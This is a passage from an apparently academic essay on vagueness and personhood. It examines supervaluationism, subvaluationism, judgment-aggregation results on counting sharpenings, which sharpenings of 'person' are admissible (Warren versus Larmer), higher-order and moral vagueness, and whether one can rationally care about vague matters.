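Subvaluationism, the mirror image of the gap view, counts a sentence as true if at least one sharpening makes it true and as false if at least one makes it false, so a borderline person both is and is not a person. List and colleagues illustrate this with a nineteenth-century New York case in which an inspector of fish oil demanded 75 dollars from a fisherman for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The inspector relied on a colloquial use of "fish" that included whales, and the fisherman on a scientific one. If both uses are admissible, a subvaluationist has to say that both men spoke truly. The court still had to decide whether the fisherman owed the money, and it ruled for the inspector. Similarly, a doctor who hears that a patient both is and is not a person would still have to decide what to do.

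Subvaluationism does not meet the second condition. "The being at 5 is a person" and "the being at 5 is not a person" both count as true, but their conjunction doesn't, because it is true on no sharpening. Ripley's students agreed with such conjunctions, so his experiment doesn't favour subvaluationism either. The steps of the sorites from 6 down to 3 all count as true, since each holds on two of the three thresholds, yet "the being at 3 is a person" is false on all three. But whenever a sentence with "or" is true, one of its halves is true, which critics of the gap view wanted. List and colleagues show that subvaluationism is the only rule that meets the other four conditions and a counterpart of the second, which concerns what follows when sentences are not true.

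If we require verdicts to be consistent and leave no gaps, no rule meets all five conditions. If we drop the fifth, the only rules left for a finite number of sharpenings are those on which a single sharpening settles every verdict, which List and colleagues call dictatorships. This matches Williamson's epistemic view, on which one threshold is correct and nobody knows which, and the theorem doesn't identify the dictator either. A classical supervaluationist can accept the same structure and add that it is indeterminate which sharpening is the dictator. But a defender of counting can't accept a dictatorship, because it makes the number of sharpenings that agree with the dictator irrelevant. The economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that certain mild conditions on combining preferences make one voter a dictator follows from the same result about judgments.

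### A majority for each being but not for both

Rules that actually count sharpenings do worse than one might expect. One example involves three sharpenings of "person" and two beings, a silent one that feels and an unfeeling one that speaks.

| Sharpening of "person" | "The silent being is a person" | "The unfeeling being is a person" | "Both are persons" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requires feeling or speech | true | true | true |
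| 2. Requires feeling | true | false | false |
| 3. Requires speech | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |

The majority verdicts are inconsistent even though each sharpening is consistent. If these beings were the only two patients on a ward, a nurse who followed the majority would write "person" on each chart but have to deny that there were two persons on the ward. As the proof above explains, this happens because sharpenings 1 and 2 form a majority, and so do 1 and 3, but these majorities share only sharpening 1, which is not a majority by itself.

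A higher quota can prevent the contradiction. "The silent being is a person", "the unfeeling being is a person" and "they are not both persons" can't all be true, although any two of them can. Let k be the number of sentences in the largest set that, like this one, is inconsistent but becomes consistent if we remove any one sentence. The verdict is always consistent if the quota is above (k − 1)/k. If each of k sentences is true on more than that share of the sharpenings, each is false on fewer than 1/k of them. These shares add up to less than 1, so all k sentences are true on at least one sharpening, which is impossible if they contradict each other.

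With k equal to 3, the quota must be above two thirds, and neither being on the ward reaches it. The sorites requires a higher quota. In the model, "the being at 6 is a person", the three steps down to 3 and "the being at 3 is not a person" form an inconsistent set of five, so the quota must be above four fifths. McBrayer's sixteen-year-old is about six thousand daily steps away from the fertilised egg, so the quota must be above 99.98 per cent. At that level, counting sharpenings hardly differs from requiring super-truth. It is also odd that whether a being counts as a person should depend on how long an argument we might want to discuss.

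Even a safe quota doesn't satisfy the second condition. Suppose we add a fourth sharpening, which requires feeling, speech or self-recognition. It classifies our two beings just as the first does, so each is now a person on three of the four sharpenings, which meets the two-thirds quota. But "Both are persons" is true on only two, and so is its denial, so neither counts as true. Adding a near copy of an existing sharpening has also made both beings count as persons, which is the measure problem again. List and colleagues note that only a quota of 100 per cent, which amounts to supervaluationism, guarantees the second condition.

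### When majorities are safe

Simple majority verdicts are always consistent if the sharpenings can be arranged in a line so that, for every sentence under discussion, those that make it true are all on one side and those that make it false are all on the other. The thresholds 4, 5 and 6 meet this condition for claims like "the being at 4 is a person" and "the being at 5 is a person". Any majority then includes the middle sharpening, so the overall verdict is the one we get by setting the threshold at 5.

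List and colleagues think a single vague word could conceivably work this way, but see no reason to expect it when there are several vague words or several sources of disagreement. "Person" combines several traits, so it is a poor candidate. Even the simple model gives consistent results only for a limited range of sentences. "The being at 5 is a person and the being at 4 is not" is true only when the threshold is 5, so it is false on sharpenings with lower thresholds and on those with higher ones. Each half of the sentence is true on most sharpenings, but the whole is false on most. We could avoid this by using the threshold of 5 to decide whether every sentence is true, but that would draw a sharp line between 4 and 5, the kind of line supervaluationists set out to avoid.

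### Which condition should a defender of counting drop?

The third condition is worth keeping, since it would be perverse to overrule sharpenings that agree about everything. Dropping the fifth means ignoring some sharpenings while still requiring the rest to be unanimous, which doesn't help anyone who wants to count sharpenings. Dropping the first would be reasonable if the sharpenings of "person" could be put in a neat order, but the ward example shows that this may not be possible.

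List and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for a single fixed pattern of votes. This answers another objection to the first condition, that a rule need not cope with every imaginable combination of votes because the admissible sharpenings of "person" are fixed. This version replaces the fourth condition with the requirement that two sentences have the same status if exactly the same sharpenings accept them. Every rule that simply counts votes meets this requirement, so the objection does not help a defender of counting.

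Rejecting the fourth condition is more promising. We could take majority votes on a few basic sentences and work out the rest by logic. Suppose the basic sentences are "the first being on the ward is a person" and "the second being on the ward is a person". Each has a majority, so we conclude that both beings are persons, although that is true on only one sharpening in three. This method requires basic sentences with no logical links between them. If the links between "person" and "can be wronged" are part of what the words mean, claims about personhood and claims about wronging can't all be basic.

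Another method is to vote on the sentences in a fixed order and skip any vote whose result already follows from earlier ones. If we vote first on "both are persons", the result is no. If we vote next on the silent being, it counts as a person, and it follows that the unfeeling being does not. If we vote on the unfeeling being second, the results for the two beings are reversed. The order of voting is a poor reason for denying a patient a right to life. A third method is to choose the consistent set of verdicts that disagrees least with all the votes taken together. For the three sentences in the table, the verdicts of all three sharpenings tie for the least disagreement.

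That leaves the second condition, which David Lewis was already willing to drop in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979). Lewis says that speakers usually accept a sentence as true when it is true on enough of the reasonable ways of drawing the boundary. He calls such a sentence "true enough" and admits that valid reasoning can lead from sentences that are true enough to one that isn't. How much is enough depends on the conversation. "France is hexagonal" is acceptable among people who have just let "Italy is boot-shaped" pass, but not after somebody has pointed out that Italy isn't really shaped like a boot. This describes ordinary talk well, but it would be an alarming test for moral standing, because a lawyer could change whether a patient counted as a person by insisting on more precise language.

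A defender of counting does better to keep the shares themselves and set no quota, as McBrayer's proposal does. The theorem doesn't apply to shares, because it concerns rules for deciding which sentences are true. On the ward, each being is a person on 2/3 of the sharpenings, and "both are persons" is true on 1/3. This is no more contradictory than a thousand-ticket lottery in which each ticket is very likely to lose but one is certain to win.

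Valid arguments also retain some force. Iacona and Iaquinto, following Dorothy Edgington, show that the conclusion of a valid argument never falls short of 1 by more than the sum of its premises' shortfalls. In the sorites from 6 to 3, the first premise has a share of 1 and each of the three steps has a share of 2/3. The shortfalls add up to 1, so the conclusion can have a share of 0, as it does, even though each step has a fairly high share.

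The logic becomes stranger once the language includes sentences about shares. Take the sentence "this being is a person, and it is a person on exactly half of the sharpenings". Its share is 1/2 if the being is a person on exactly half of the sharpenings, and 0 otherwise. When its share is 1/2, "it is a person" and "it is not a person" each have a share of 1/2 too. Both therefore follow from it on the definition of validity that Williams develops for shares, which requires that the share never drop from premise to conclusion. But "it is a person and it is not a person" doesn't follow, because its share is always 0. Williams argues that such oddities don't threaten ordinary reasoning, in which nobody mentions shares.

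The remaining difficulty is explaining what a share has to do with standing. Williams considers the idea that our confidence in a claim should match its share, so someone who knows that a being is a person on half of the sharpenings should be half confident that it is one. Iacona and Iaquinto think shares are best defended as a measure of how far it is reasonable to accept a sentence, whatever one believes about truth. This would restore the reason for caution that the gap view removed, because someone about to end the life of the being at 5 could reason like the owner of McBrayer's derelict building. But it would also change McBrayer's proposal that a being with a smaller share *has* less standing. If shares guide only our confidence, the being may have a person's full standing or none of it, and a smaller share means only that we should be less confident that it has full standing.

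## Which sharpenings of "person" are admissible

Super-truths, truth-value gaps and shares all depend on which sharpenings are admissible. The model's thresholds of 4, 5 and 6 were simply stipulated, and other choices give very different results for the beings from 0 to 10.

| Admissible thresholds | Definitely persons | Unsettled | Definitely not persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 5 to 10 | none | 0 to 4 |
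| 4 to 6 | 6 to 10 | 4 and 5 | 0 to 3 |
| 2 to 8 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 7 | 0 and 1 |
| 0 to 11 (at 11, nobody is a person) | none | 0 to 10 | none |

A claim that is true on every sharpening in a set is also true on every sharpening in any subset. Adding sharpenings can therefore turn a super-truth into an unsettled claim, but never the reverse. Removing them can settle a disputed case without anyone learning more about it. Somebody who wants the being at 5 to be a person can drop the threshold of 6, and somebody who wants the opposite can drop 4 and 5. Only logical truths such as "it is a person or it is not" stay super-true whichever sharpenings we admit.

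McBrayer calls the choice of admissible sharpenings "the real issue" and complains that supervaluationists have not satisfactorily explained how to make it. His case of a foetus that is a borderline person from conception to birth requires only two sharpenings, one that counts the foetus as a person at every stage of development and one that counts it as a person at none. Larmer's theory of personhood seems to supply the first and Warren's the second, so the case depends largely on whether both are admissible.

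### Warren and Larmer

Each theory is more like a family of sharpenings than a single sharpening, because it leaves details that can be made precise in different ways. Warren left open which combinations of her five traits are enough, and Larmer's condition, the potential for human-like consciousness, contains the vague words "potential" and "human-like". Larmer's condition is also only sufficient, so to get a sharpening from it we have to add that nothing without that potential is a person. With that addition, the two families give these results.

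| Being | Only Warren's family admitted | Only Larmer's family admitted | Both admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult | definitely a person | definitely a person | definitely a person |
| Newly fertilised egg | definitely not | definitely a person | unsettled |
| Human being whose consciousness is permanently gone | definitely not | definitely not | definitely not |
| Extraterrestrial that has all five traits, but whose consciousness is only somewhat like ours | definitely a person | unsettled | unsettled |

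Suppose Larmer's and Warren's theories are both admissible sharpenings of "person". On the gap view, Larmer's claim that a fertilised egg is a person is then not true, and neither is Warren's denial. Both philosophers have mistaken one way of drawing the line for the only way. It is odd that we could establish this without looking at their reasons. On classical supervaluationism, one of them is right about the egg, but there is no fact as to which.

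Now suppose instead that the theories are competing claims and at least one is false. The sharpenings that belong to a false theory are inadmissible, however many people accept it. If Warren is right, the borderline persons are mostly beings whose mental capacities are still developing. They might include some foetuses, since McBrayer notes that anyone who reads her list generously enough to include infants can hardly exclude a nine-month foetus. If Larmer is right, the borderline cases in human development occur around fertilisation. We can't use supervaluationism to decide which theory to accept. Someone who can't decide between them is uncertain in the ordinary way, and that gives her no grounds for saying that the egg's status is unsettled.

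Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, distinguishes two reasons one may be unsure whether an abortion at 150 days is permissible. The first is not knowing which moral theory is right or when personhood begins, and the second is that "permissible" is vague. Yet Wen illustrates two sharpenings of "permissible" with one made by a philosopher who supports abortion and another made by an activist who opposes it. These two people seem to disagree morally, and the activist would hardly accept that she had merely chosen one of several acceptable ways to use the word.

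### Disagreement and vagueness

Some philosophers who believe in moral facts would gladly attribute such disputes to vagueness, since their critics ask why people go on disagreeing about morality if there are facts to find. Russ Shafer-Landau answers that some moral questions have no determinate answer, so even ideal judges would not converge on one. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, calls this the "vagueness defence" and finds a similar suggestion in Derek Parfit. Parfit thought that people who disagree about whether an act is wrong may assume that it must be either wrong or not wrong, and that they might often stop disagreeing if they gave up this assumption. Warren and Larmer might likewise stop arguing about the egg if they came to believe that nothing settled its status.

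Dougherty describes a difficulty for this defence. People who wonder whether Cornelius, a one-year-old cat who is losing interest in string, is still a kitten will soon agree that he is a borderline case. Why wouldn't ideal judges do the same with a vague moral question? Some realists reply that these judges would not really disagree, but would only fail to agree on a verdict because none of them would have one. This describes two people who have no verdict on Cornelius well, but Warren and Larmer each have a verdict and an argument for it. Both would reject "the egg is a borderline person" as a mistaken third view.

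One test is whether the parties to a dispute could regard the choice of a line as arbitrary. Two followers of Warren might disagree about whether a child reasons well enough to be a person at fourteen months or only at fifteen, and then come to think that nothing about the child makes one answer better than the other. Larmer couldn't think this about a line that excluded embryos, since on his view it would deny a right to life to beings that have one. By this test, the followers' dispute is due to vagueness and the dispute between Warren and Larmer is not. The test isn't conclusive, because Parfit may be right that people can be wrong about whether their question has an answer. But it puts the burden of proof on those who say that a dispute like Warren and Larmer's is only about where to draw a line.

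Requiring sharpenings to preserve the word's clear cases doesn't settle the matter either. Larmer thinks a fertilised egg is clearly a person, and Warren thinks it clearly isn't. If sharpenings must preserve both verdicts, none are admissible, and the method breaks down because every sentence, even a contradiction, is trivially true on all admissible sharpenings and so super-true. If they need preserve neither, we must admit both the sharpenings that count the egg as a person and those that don't. We could require them to preserve the verdict most speakers share, but then majority opinion would decide whether a fertilised egg is a person.

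### Tappenden's answer to the charge of circularity

An admissible sharpening must also respect the links between words, and this requirement can look circular. "If it is a person, it can be wronged" is super-true because it holds on every admissible sharpening, but any sharpening that made it false would be inadmissible because it would break the link between "person" and "can be wronged". The sentence's super-truth then seems guaranteed by the choice of sharpenings, just as a club's members would approve its rules unanimously if it admitted only people who supported them.

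Oms (2010), in *Truth-Functional and Penumbral Intuitions*, sets out an answer by Jamie Tappenden, which begins with an invented word, "tung". Anything above 200 kilograms is tung, anything below 100 kilograms is not, and there is no other rule. Suppose that "heavy" has the same clear cases, and consider two crates that weigh 120 and 150 kilograms. We could sharpen "tung" so that the lighter crate is tung and the heavier one isn't, since neither rule forbids it. But nobody who understands "heavy" would sharpen it like that. A word's clear cases are therefore not enough to determine its admissible sharpenings. Speakers must also know that there are certain sentences no sharpening may make false, such as "if the lighter crate is heavy, so is the heavier one".

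Tappenden calls a sentence pre-analytic if anyone who understands it knows not to sharpen its words in a way that would make it false. He takes this notion as basic and defines an admissible sharpening as one that makes no pre-analytic sentence false. This breaks the circle, because we can identify pre-analytic sentences from what speakers understand before we consider any sharpenings. The definition therefore guarantees that pre-analytic sentences are super-true. We can still use sharpenings to work out what several of these sentences jointly imply, and which tempting sentences, such as the converse of a penumbral connection, they don't imply.

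Tappenden, who is not a supervaluationist, thinks that a protected sentence is never false but need not be true. If Joe is taller than John and both are borderline cases of "tall", "if John is tall, Joe is" has no truth value on his account, because neither of its parts has one. People take it for a truth because they use it to correct mistakes. When somebody says that John is tall and Joe isn't, we reply that if John is tall, Joe is, and the speaker takes the remark back. Our reply works as long as it isn't false. Keefe objected that a false sentence might work just as well if it got the message across. Oms answers that this would be a different kind of correction. The kind Tappenden describes works only because, when a sentence isn't false, its negation can't be true.

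A supervaluationist can adopt Tappenden's definition of admissibility without his account of truth. The definition works well for "heavy" and "tall", because all competent speakers protect the same sentences. They agree on much less about "person". They would presumably protect "whatever matches a person in every relevant respect is a person". They wouldn't all protect "the potential for consciousness makes a being a person", or its denial, since Warren and Larmer both understand the word and disagree about this. On a strict reading, Tappenden's test therefore admits both families of sharpenings, and a foetus is a borderline person at every stage. We would need reasons beyond what every competent speaker knows to get a smaller set.

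### When "admissible" is vague too

Even if we agreed on how to choose the sharpenings, the set would probably have no sharp boundary. Suppose the thresholds 4, 5 and 6 are clearly admissible, and 3 and 7 are borderline cases of "admissible". There are then four candidates for the full set.

| Candidate set | Being at 3 | Being at 5 | Being at 6 | Being at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | definitely not a person | unsettled | definitely a person | definitely a person |
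| 3 to 6 | unsettled | unsettled | definitely a person | definitely a person |
| 4 to 7 | definitely not a person | unsettled | unsettled | definitely a person |
| 3 to 7 | unsettled | unsettled | unsettled | definitely a person |

This is higher-order vagueness. The being at 6 is definitely a person on two of the candidate sets but not on the other two, so it is unsettled whether it is definitely a person. On the gap view, it is also unsettled whether "the being at 6 is a person" is true. If a hospital gave full protection to everyone who was definitely a person, its staff would not know whether the policy covered this being, and more medical tests would not help.

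A supervaluationist can also sharpen "admissible" and say that the being at 7 is definitely definitely a person. But this draws a new sharp line between 6 and 7, and we can ask again which candidate sets are acceptable. If each round raised the highest threshold by a point, then after five rounds even the being at 10 would fall below it. If the increases instead started at one point and halved each round, the highest threshold would rise from 6 towards 8 without ever reaching it, and a being at 8 would remain a person however many times we added "definitely". But any being below 8, even at 7.99, would eventually drop out. A score of 8 would then sharply divide the beings whose personhood survives every round from the rest.

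*Supervaluationism, Penumbral Connections, and the Nature of Higher-Order Vagueness* argues that higher-order vagueness is an artefact of philosophers' analysis and not a feature of ordinary language. But members of a hospital ethics committee can argue about whether a patient's status is open to doubt at all without a theory of vagueness, even though hardly anybody speaks of borderline borderline cases. It seems better to admit that "admissible" is vague and use it anyway, as courts use "reckless". Supervaluationists who do so can no longer sharply divide claims about persons into the super-true, the super-false and the unsettled.

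### Do speakers decide what "person" applies to?

Fine held that a word is vague because speakers have left its meaning unfinished. On that account, how people use "person" should determine the set of admissible sharpenings, and a small change in usage should change that set. This is plausible for "bald", but several philosophers think it is false of moral words.

In *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, Schoenfield (2016) compares asking whether an act is permissible with asking whether an apple is red. Kidd's Orange Red is an apple variety whose colour lies between orange and red. Only facts about the word "red" could settle whether it is really red, if anything could, and she doubts that anybody loses sleep over the question. People do lose sleep over whether a borderline act is permissible. Her argument assumes robust moral realism, the view that moral properties belong to the deep structure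 of the world and don't depend on how we think about it.

Schoenfield imagines a community just like ours, except that it uses "permissible" a little more freely. Its members say that a father may look away from his two-year-old in a park for 50 seconds, and we say that he may not. If this difference changes what the word applies to, a linguistic anthropologist could end a couple's agonising over an abortion at 150 days by showing them her survey data. Schoenfield thinks this would be a sensible way to settle whether someone is bald, but not whether an abortion is permissible.

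If the difference in usage changes nothing, something else must keep the reference of "permissible" fixed. One precise property might be so well suited to be the referent that the word refers to it however usage varies, but then the word is not semantically undecided. Or several precise properties might be equally well suited, and then the word would remain undecided between them even if everybody agreed about every act. Schoenfield can't see how speakers could make such a word precise, even in a perfect language. She concludes that if robust moral realism is true and there is moral vagueness, the vagueness lies in the moral facts.

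Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, agrees that moral words have stable reference but thinks they can also be semantically undecided. On Sud's theory, "wrong" refers to whatever property makes it most rational to move from "that act was wrong" to blaming the person who did it. Which particular acts people call wrong doesn't affect the reference, so a more lenient community means the same by "wrong" as we do, provided that it connects the word with blame in the same way. Suppose it is unsettled whether one may amputate a bystander's arm to save five lives, and consider two precise properties, "wrong-1" and "wrong-2", of which the amputation has only the first. Sud finds it incredible that blame should be determinately more rational as a response to one of these properties than to the other. "Wrong" is therefore semantically undecided between them, and a survey of which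 acts people call wrong could not settle the matter.

Schoenfield anticipated this kind of reply and argued that a perfect language would also need moral words, which would be vague for the same reason. Sud answers with two more invented words, "elecuark" and "quarton". One refers to the property of being an electron and the other to the property of being a quark, but nobody has said which is which. A language with these words is vague even if its words refer only to fundamental properties, and this doesn't make electrons vague. An artificial language could have a separate precise word for wrong-1, wrong-2 and so on, even if no human could learn it. This is a good reply, but it commits the realist to a vast number of moral properties that barely differ from one another, which Sud admits we may not find attractive.

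Wen takes the other side of Schoenfield's dilemma and accepts that the reference of moral words can shift. The name "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland and came to refer to the island, apparently through a misunderstanding. Wen thinks that usage influences what "permissible" refers to in the same uncontrolled way, much as human activity influences the climate. If so, the couple could not be certain of the answer from the survey data. But if usage has any influence, the surveys are still some evidence about whether the abortion is permissible, simply because they are evidence about a word, which is what seemed absurd.

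Wen concedes that robust realists will find the account hard to accept. It suits a more modest realism, on which some moral claims are true but "it is a fact that genocide is wrong" means no more than "genocide is wrong". The account also gives up the law of excluded middle for borderline cases, so its defenders could not insist that a borderline foetus is either a person or not a person. Most supervaluationists adopted their theory partly to keep such claims.

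An epistemic account of moral vagueness is also an alternative. *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* (Hawthorne, 2022) argues that recent objections to it fail.

### Is "person" like "permissible"?

Sud lists "being a person", along with "being conscious", among the expressions that are probably both stable and open to sorites arguments. This seems right for some uses of "person" but not for all. Suppose a hotel charges by the number of persons in a room and doesn't count children under two. The hotel has given the word a narrower use, so the receptionist doesn't disagree with us about infants. Now suppose people in a neighbouring country call foetuses persons from the twentieth week, hold funerals for them and prosecute anyone who kills one. If we don't call foetuses persons at that age, we would naturally say that they disagree with us. Their word has the same practical role as ours, and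 that seems to matter more than the small difference in where they apply it.

The objection from stable reference therefore applies to the moral use of "person", but it has much less force against the descriptive use, on which a person is just a self-aware, reasoning being. Usage can fix the admissible sharpenings of the descriptive word, as it does for "bald", and an anthropologist could help us find them.

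### What would settle the choice

For the moral use of "person", Sud's theory suggests a better criterion than usage. If the word's practical role is to take us from "this being is a person" to granting it a right to life, a sharpening is admissible when no other sharpening makes that step more rational. On this criterion, Warren and Larmer offer rival answers to a moral question, and objections to their theories help determine which sharpenings are admissible. Critics of arguments from potential often point out, as McBrayer does, that we don't give a potential president the rights of a president. Larmer can reply that he regards the foetus as an actual person, but he still has to explain why the potential for consciousness should give a being rights before it is conscious. Warren has to explain why an adult keeps her rights while in a deep sleep.

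Even if such arguments eventually ruled out one of the two families, many sharpenings would remain, because no moral argument is likely to favour one millisecond of fertilisation over the next, or one week of a child's learning to reason over another. These are the sharpenings we have most reason to call admissible. Someone who accepts Schoenfield's conclusion could arrive at the same set, but she would hold that the moral facts, rather than the word "person", leave the choice between them open.

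The arguments might also fail to rule out either family. Perhaps there are good reasons for counting potential and good reasons for counting only present capacities, and neither set is stronger. A foetus would then really be a borderline person from conception to birth. But this is a substantial moral claim, which both Warren and Larmer would deny, and being unable to decide between the two families doesn't show that it is true.

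## Whether it matters in itself on which side of a vague boundary a being falls

Suppose moral argument has narrowed the admissible sharpenings of "person" until they differ by only a few weeks of a child's development, and a child has just reached those weeks. Her parents know exactly what she can feel, remember and understand. Andrew Bacon holds in *Vagueness and Thought* (2018) that once we know every precise fact, it is irrational to go on caring about the vague questions that remain. This implies that her parents shouldn't care whether she is a person, at least not for its own sake. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, replies that Bacon's view is plausible for pain but not for moral permissibility.

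### Bacon's thesis

People care about some things only for the sake of others. A woman waiting for the result of a cancer test cares whether it is positive, but only because she cares whether she has cancer. If she learned in some other way that she was healthy, it would be irrational to go on worrying about the test. Bacon holds that we can rationally care about vague matters only in this way, for the sake of precise ones. Spencer illustrates the view with a fossil from the back yard. We may reasonably care whether it is very old. But suppose we learn its exact age, and it is a borderline case of "very old". We may still be unsure whether the fossil is very old, but on Bacon's view we can no longer rationally care.

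The view assumes that someone who knows every precise fact can still be uncertain about something. If Harry has exactly 30,000 hairs and is a borderline case of "bald", it seems reasonable for someone who knows the number to be unsure whether he is bald. Another argument for the assumption concerns learning. If a reliable friend tells us that Harry is bald, we should become more confident that he has one hair than that he has 30,000, without ruling out either. Precise information couldn't have this effect, because it would either rule out one of the two numbers or leave their relative likelihood as it was. So what we learn from the friend must be vague.

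Bacon's thesis can also be put in terms of utilities, which are numbers for how desirable each possibility is. A possibility is a complete way things might be, as far as a rational person can tell. In one possibility Harry has 30,000 hairs and is bald, and in another he has 30,000 hairs and isn't. Bacon's rule is that two possibilities that agree on every precise fact must have the same utility.

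| Possibility | Is the being at 5 a person? | Utilities the rule allows | Utilities the rule forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold is 4 | yes | 7 | 10 |
| The threshold is 5 | yes | 7 | 10 |
| The threshold is 6 | no | 7 | 0 |

Someone who follows the rule can still value the life of a being at 9 more than that of a being at 5, because their scores differ. But the rule forbids her to wish that the being at 5 counted as a person while its capacities stayed exactly the same.

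The rule conflicts with much of what philosophers say about value. Their lists of things worth wanting for their own sake usually include pleasure, friendship, knowledge and beauty, all of which have borderline cases. But *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a blog post that predates Bacon's book, argues that most apparently vague aims are graded ones described loosely. A man who doesn't want to go bald presumably doesn't care whether the English word "bald" applies to him. He wants other people not to think less of his looks, and a large bald patch worries him more than a slightly receding hairline. Someone who wants a restful night wants more rest rather than less, and trades it off against staying up late. The post allows one possible exception, a child on her first flight who longs to be inside a cloud. She cares about clouds as such, and it may be vague whether the plane was ever fully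 inside one.

### Pain and the threshold for pain

Spencer thinks pain supports Bacon's view, even though it looks like a counterexample because hardly anything seems more worth caring about. Suppose that sensations have exact degrees of painfulness, and that a sensation counts as a pain if its degree exceeds some threshold. Somebody has a mild sensation that is a borderline pain, and we know its degree. If we still hoped that it wasn't a pain, we would be hoping that the threshold for "pain" was higher than that degree. That would be a bizarre hope, because the sensation feels the same wherever the threshold is. It is sensible to care how much the sensation hurts, but we already know that from its exact degree.

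Friendship and beauty seem to work the same way. If we know exactly how two people treat and feel about each other, there is little point in also wanting their relationship to count as "friendship".

A bizarre desire may not be irrational. On a view often associated with Hume, it is never irrational to desire something for its own sake. If that view is right, Bacon's thesis fails at once. Bacon can't easily reply that bizarre desires are irrational, because he accepts that many of them can be rational. He thinks it can be rational to care for its own sake whether a glass is at least 65.7 per cent full, but not whether it is at least pretty full. Spencer finds it hard to believe that only one of these desires is rational. But he doesn't rely on Hume's view, because he wants a counterexample that would persuade even somebody who thinks bizarre desires are irrational.

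### A father who looks away

He finds one in Schoenfield's example of a father watching his two-year-old in a park. In a draft of the paper, Spencer supposes that the father, Darryl, looks at his phone for 30 seconds before he remembers that he alone is responsible for her. If this is a borderline case of a permissible lapse, Darryl may know all the precise facts, including exactly how negligent and self-indulgent he was, and still be unsure whether he acted permissibly. He hopes that he did.

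This hope has the same form as the bizarre hope about pain. Darryl hopes that the threshold for permissible lapses is at least 30 seconds. Yet this is an ordinary hope for a parent, and an exhausted parent might want to look away for exactly as long as is permissible. We would think worse of Darryl if he didn't care whether he had mistreated his daughter. Philosophers have long argued about whether a fully rational person could be indifferent to morality, but Bacon's rule implies the stranger claim that such a person sometimes must be.

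Spencer makes the same point about Jewish dietary law. Some food is presumably borderline kosher, but an observant person who knows every precise fact about her lunch can still hope that it was kosher. Consent also has borderline cases. If a man agrees to be touched only by bald people, and Harry, who is borderline bald, touches him, it may be borderline whether Harry did anything wrong.

Darryl already knows how much danger his daughter was in and what other parents would think of him, so a defender of Bacon cannot easily say that his worry is really about something precise like this. A more promising reply is that we may not be imagining a borderline case at all. We may be picturing a father who suspects that there is a good reason, unknown to him, why 30 seconds is too long. If he became convinced that no reason favours a limit of 29 seconds over one of 31, his worry might fade. I find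 the case less clear when it is described this way. Even so, Bacon accepts that "Darryl mistreated his daughter" is either true or false, and if it might be true, it is hard to see why a decent father should stop caring.

### When one outcome is better than another

Spencer's argument from betterness doesn't depend on our reaction to a particular father. Suppose two outcomes differ only in that somebody has a long, mild pain in one and a short pain in the other. The outcome with the short pain is better if that pain is also mild, but worse if it is excruciating. If we increase the intensity of the short pain in a million tiny steps, we should reach a point where it is borderline which outcome is better. Call the outcomes at that point Long and Short. The letters in the table stand for the utilities of the four possibilities.

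| | Long is better | Short is better |
|---|---|---|
| Long happens | a | b |
| Short happens | c | d |

Someone who wants the better outcome prefers Long if Long is better, so a is greater than c. She prefers Short if Short is better, so d is greater than b. But the possibilities in each row agree on every precise fact, so Bacon's rule requires a to equal b and c to equal d. Then a is greater than c and c is greater than a, which is impossible. So anyone who follows the rule must sometimes fail to prefer an outcome on the supposition that it is better.

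Bacon's defenders could deny that it is ever borderline which of two fully precise outcomes is better. Spencer thinks this isn't credible, because the worst short pain that is still better than the long one seems as impossible to identify as the last hair that keeps a man from being bald. Bacon's defenders could also deny that rational people must be free to defer to betterness in this way. On Bacon's assumptions, some precise relation between outcomes necessarily coincides with betterness, so they could recommend following that relation instead. But somebody who is unsure which outcome is better doesn't know which precise relation to follow, and she wanted the better outcome, not the one favored by a particular precise relation.

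### If borderline claims are neither true nor false

Bacon and Spencer both assume that every claim is true or false. Classical supervaluationists agree, so these arguments carry over to their view, although it may be indeterminate whether Darryl's hope comes true. Williams (2014) explains in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, however, that someone who accepts the gap view should have no confidence in a claim known to be borderline or in its negation. So on this view, once Darryl knows all the precise facts, he no longer has two open possibilities to prefer between.

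Bacon's rule then holds trivially, because possibilities with the same precise facts also have the same truths. *Vagueness and Decision*, a chapter of Bacon's book, describes a similar result for theories that trace vagueness to language. On those theories, it is natural to think that only attitudes to precise matters determine how it is rational to act.

Saving the rule this way has a drawback. Suppose Harry has fewer hairs than Harrier, and both are borderline bald. Spencer thinks we can reasonably be more confident that Harry is bald than that Harrier is. The gap view implies that we should have no confidence in either claim. It likewise implies that we should be no more confident that the being at 5 is a person than that the being at 4 is.

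Spencer also argues that we can rationally care whether our beliefs are true, even about vague matters. Suppose people guess the largest number of hairs one could pluck from a man's head without making him bald, and between them they guess every candidate number. If every claim is true or false, one guess is right, although none is definitely right. Spencer concedes in his draft that things might be different if accuracy were a matter of definite truth. On the gap view, accuracy is a matter of definite truth, so this argument no longer works either.

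Darryl could still care whether his lapse was *definitely* permissible, even under Bacon's rule, because this is a precise matter in a model with exact thresholds. But he might regret learning that it isn't true that he acted permissibly, and be relieved to learn that it isn't true that he acted impermissibly. The gap view doesn't settle which of these should matter more. Williams gives a less troubling example, the "pepple", which is half pear and half apple. On the gap view, how much we want to eat an apple is independent of how much we would like a pepple. Concern for persons would similarly leave our attitude to borderline persons open. On a view with degrees of truth, by contrast, the value of eating a pepple contributes to the value of eating an apple in proportion to how far a pepple counts as an apple.

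MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, denies that we are ordinarily uncertain about borderline cases, though he allows that a claim such as "Richard is tall" is true or false. In an example he takes from Stephen Schiffer, Miguel is a borderline case of "tall", "bald", "smart" and "funny". If we gave each description an independent probability of one half, we should think there was only a 1 in 16 chance that all four applied. In fact we are about as torn over the combined description as over each part. MacFarlane thinks this is because we haven't decided where to draw the lines, so there is nothing yet to speculate about. This is a good account of "tall", but it is less convincing for Darryl, because deciding how to use the word "mistreat" wouldn't settle whether he mistreated his daughter.

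### Is "person" like "pain"?

Spencer doesn't discuss personhood, so applying these arguments to it goes beyond what he says. When "person" is used descriptively, the same seems to hold for personhood as for pain. The parents of the child in the borderline weeks already know exactly how self-aware she is and how well she reasons. If they also hoped that she was a person, they would be hoping that the threshold was low enough to include her, which would make no difference to her life.

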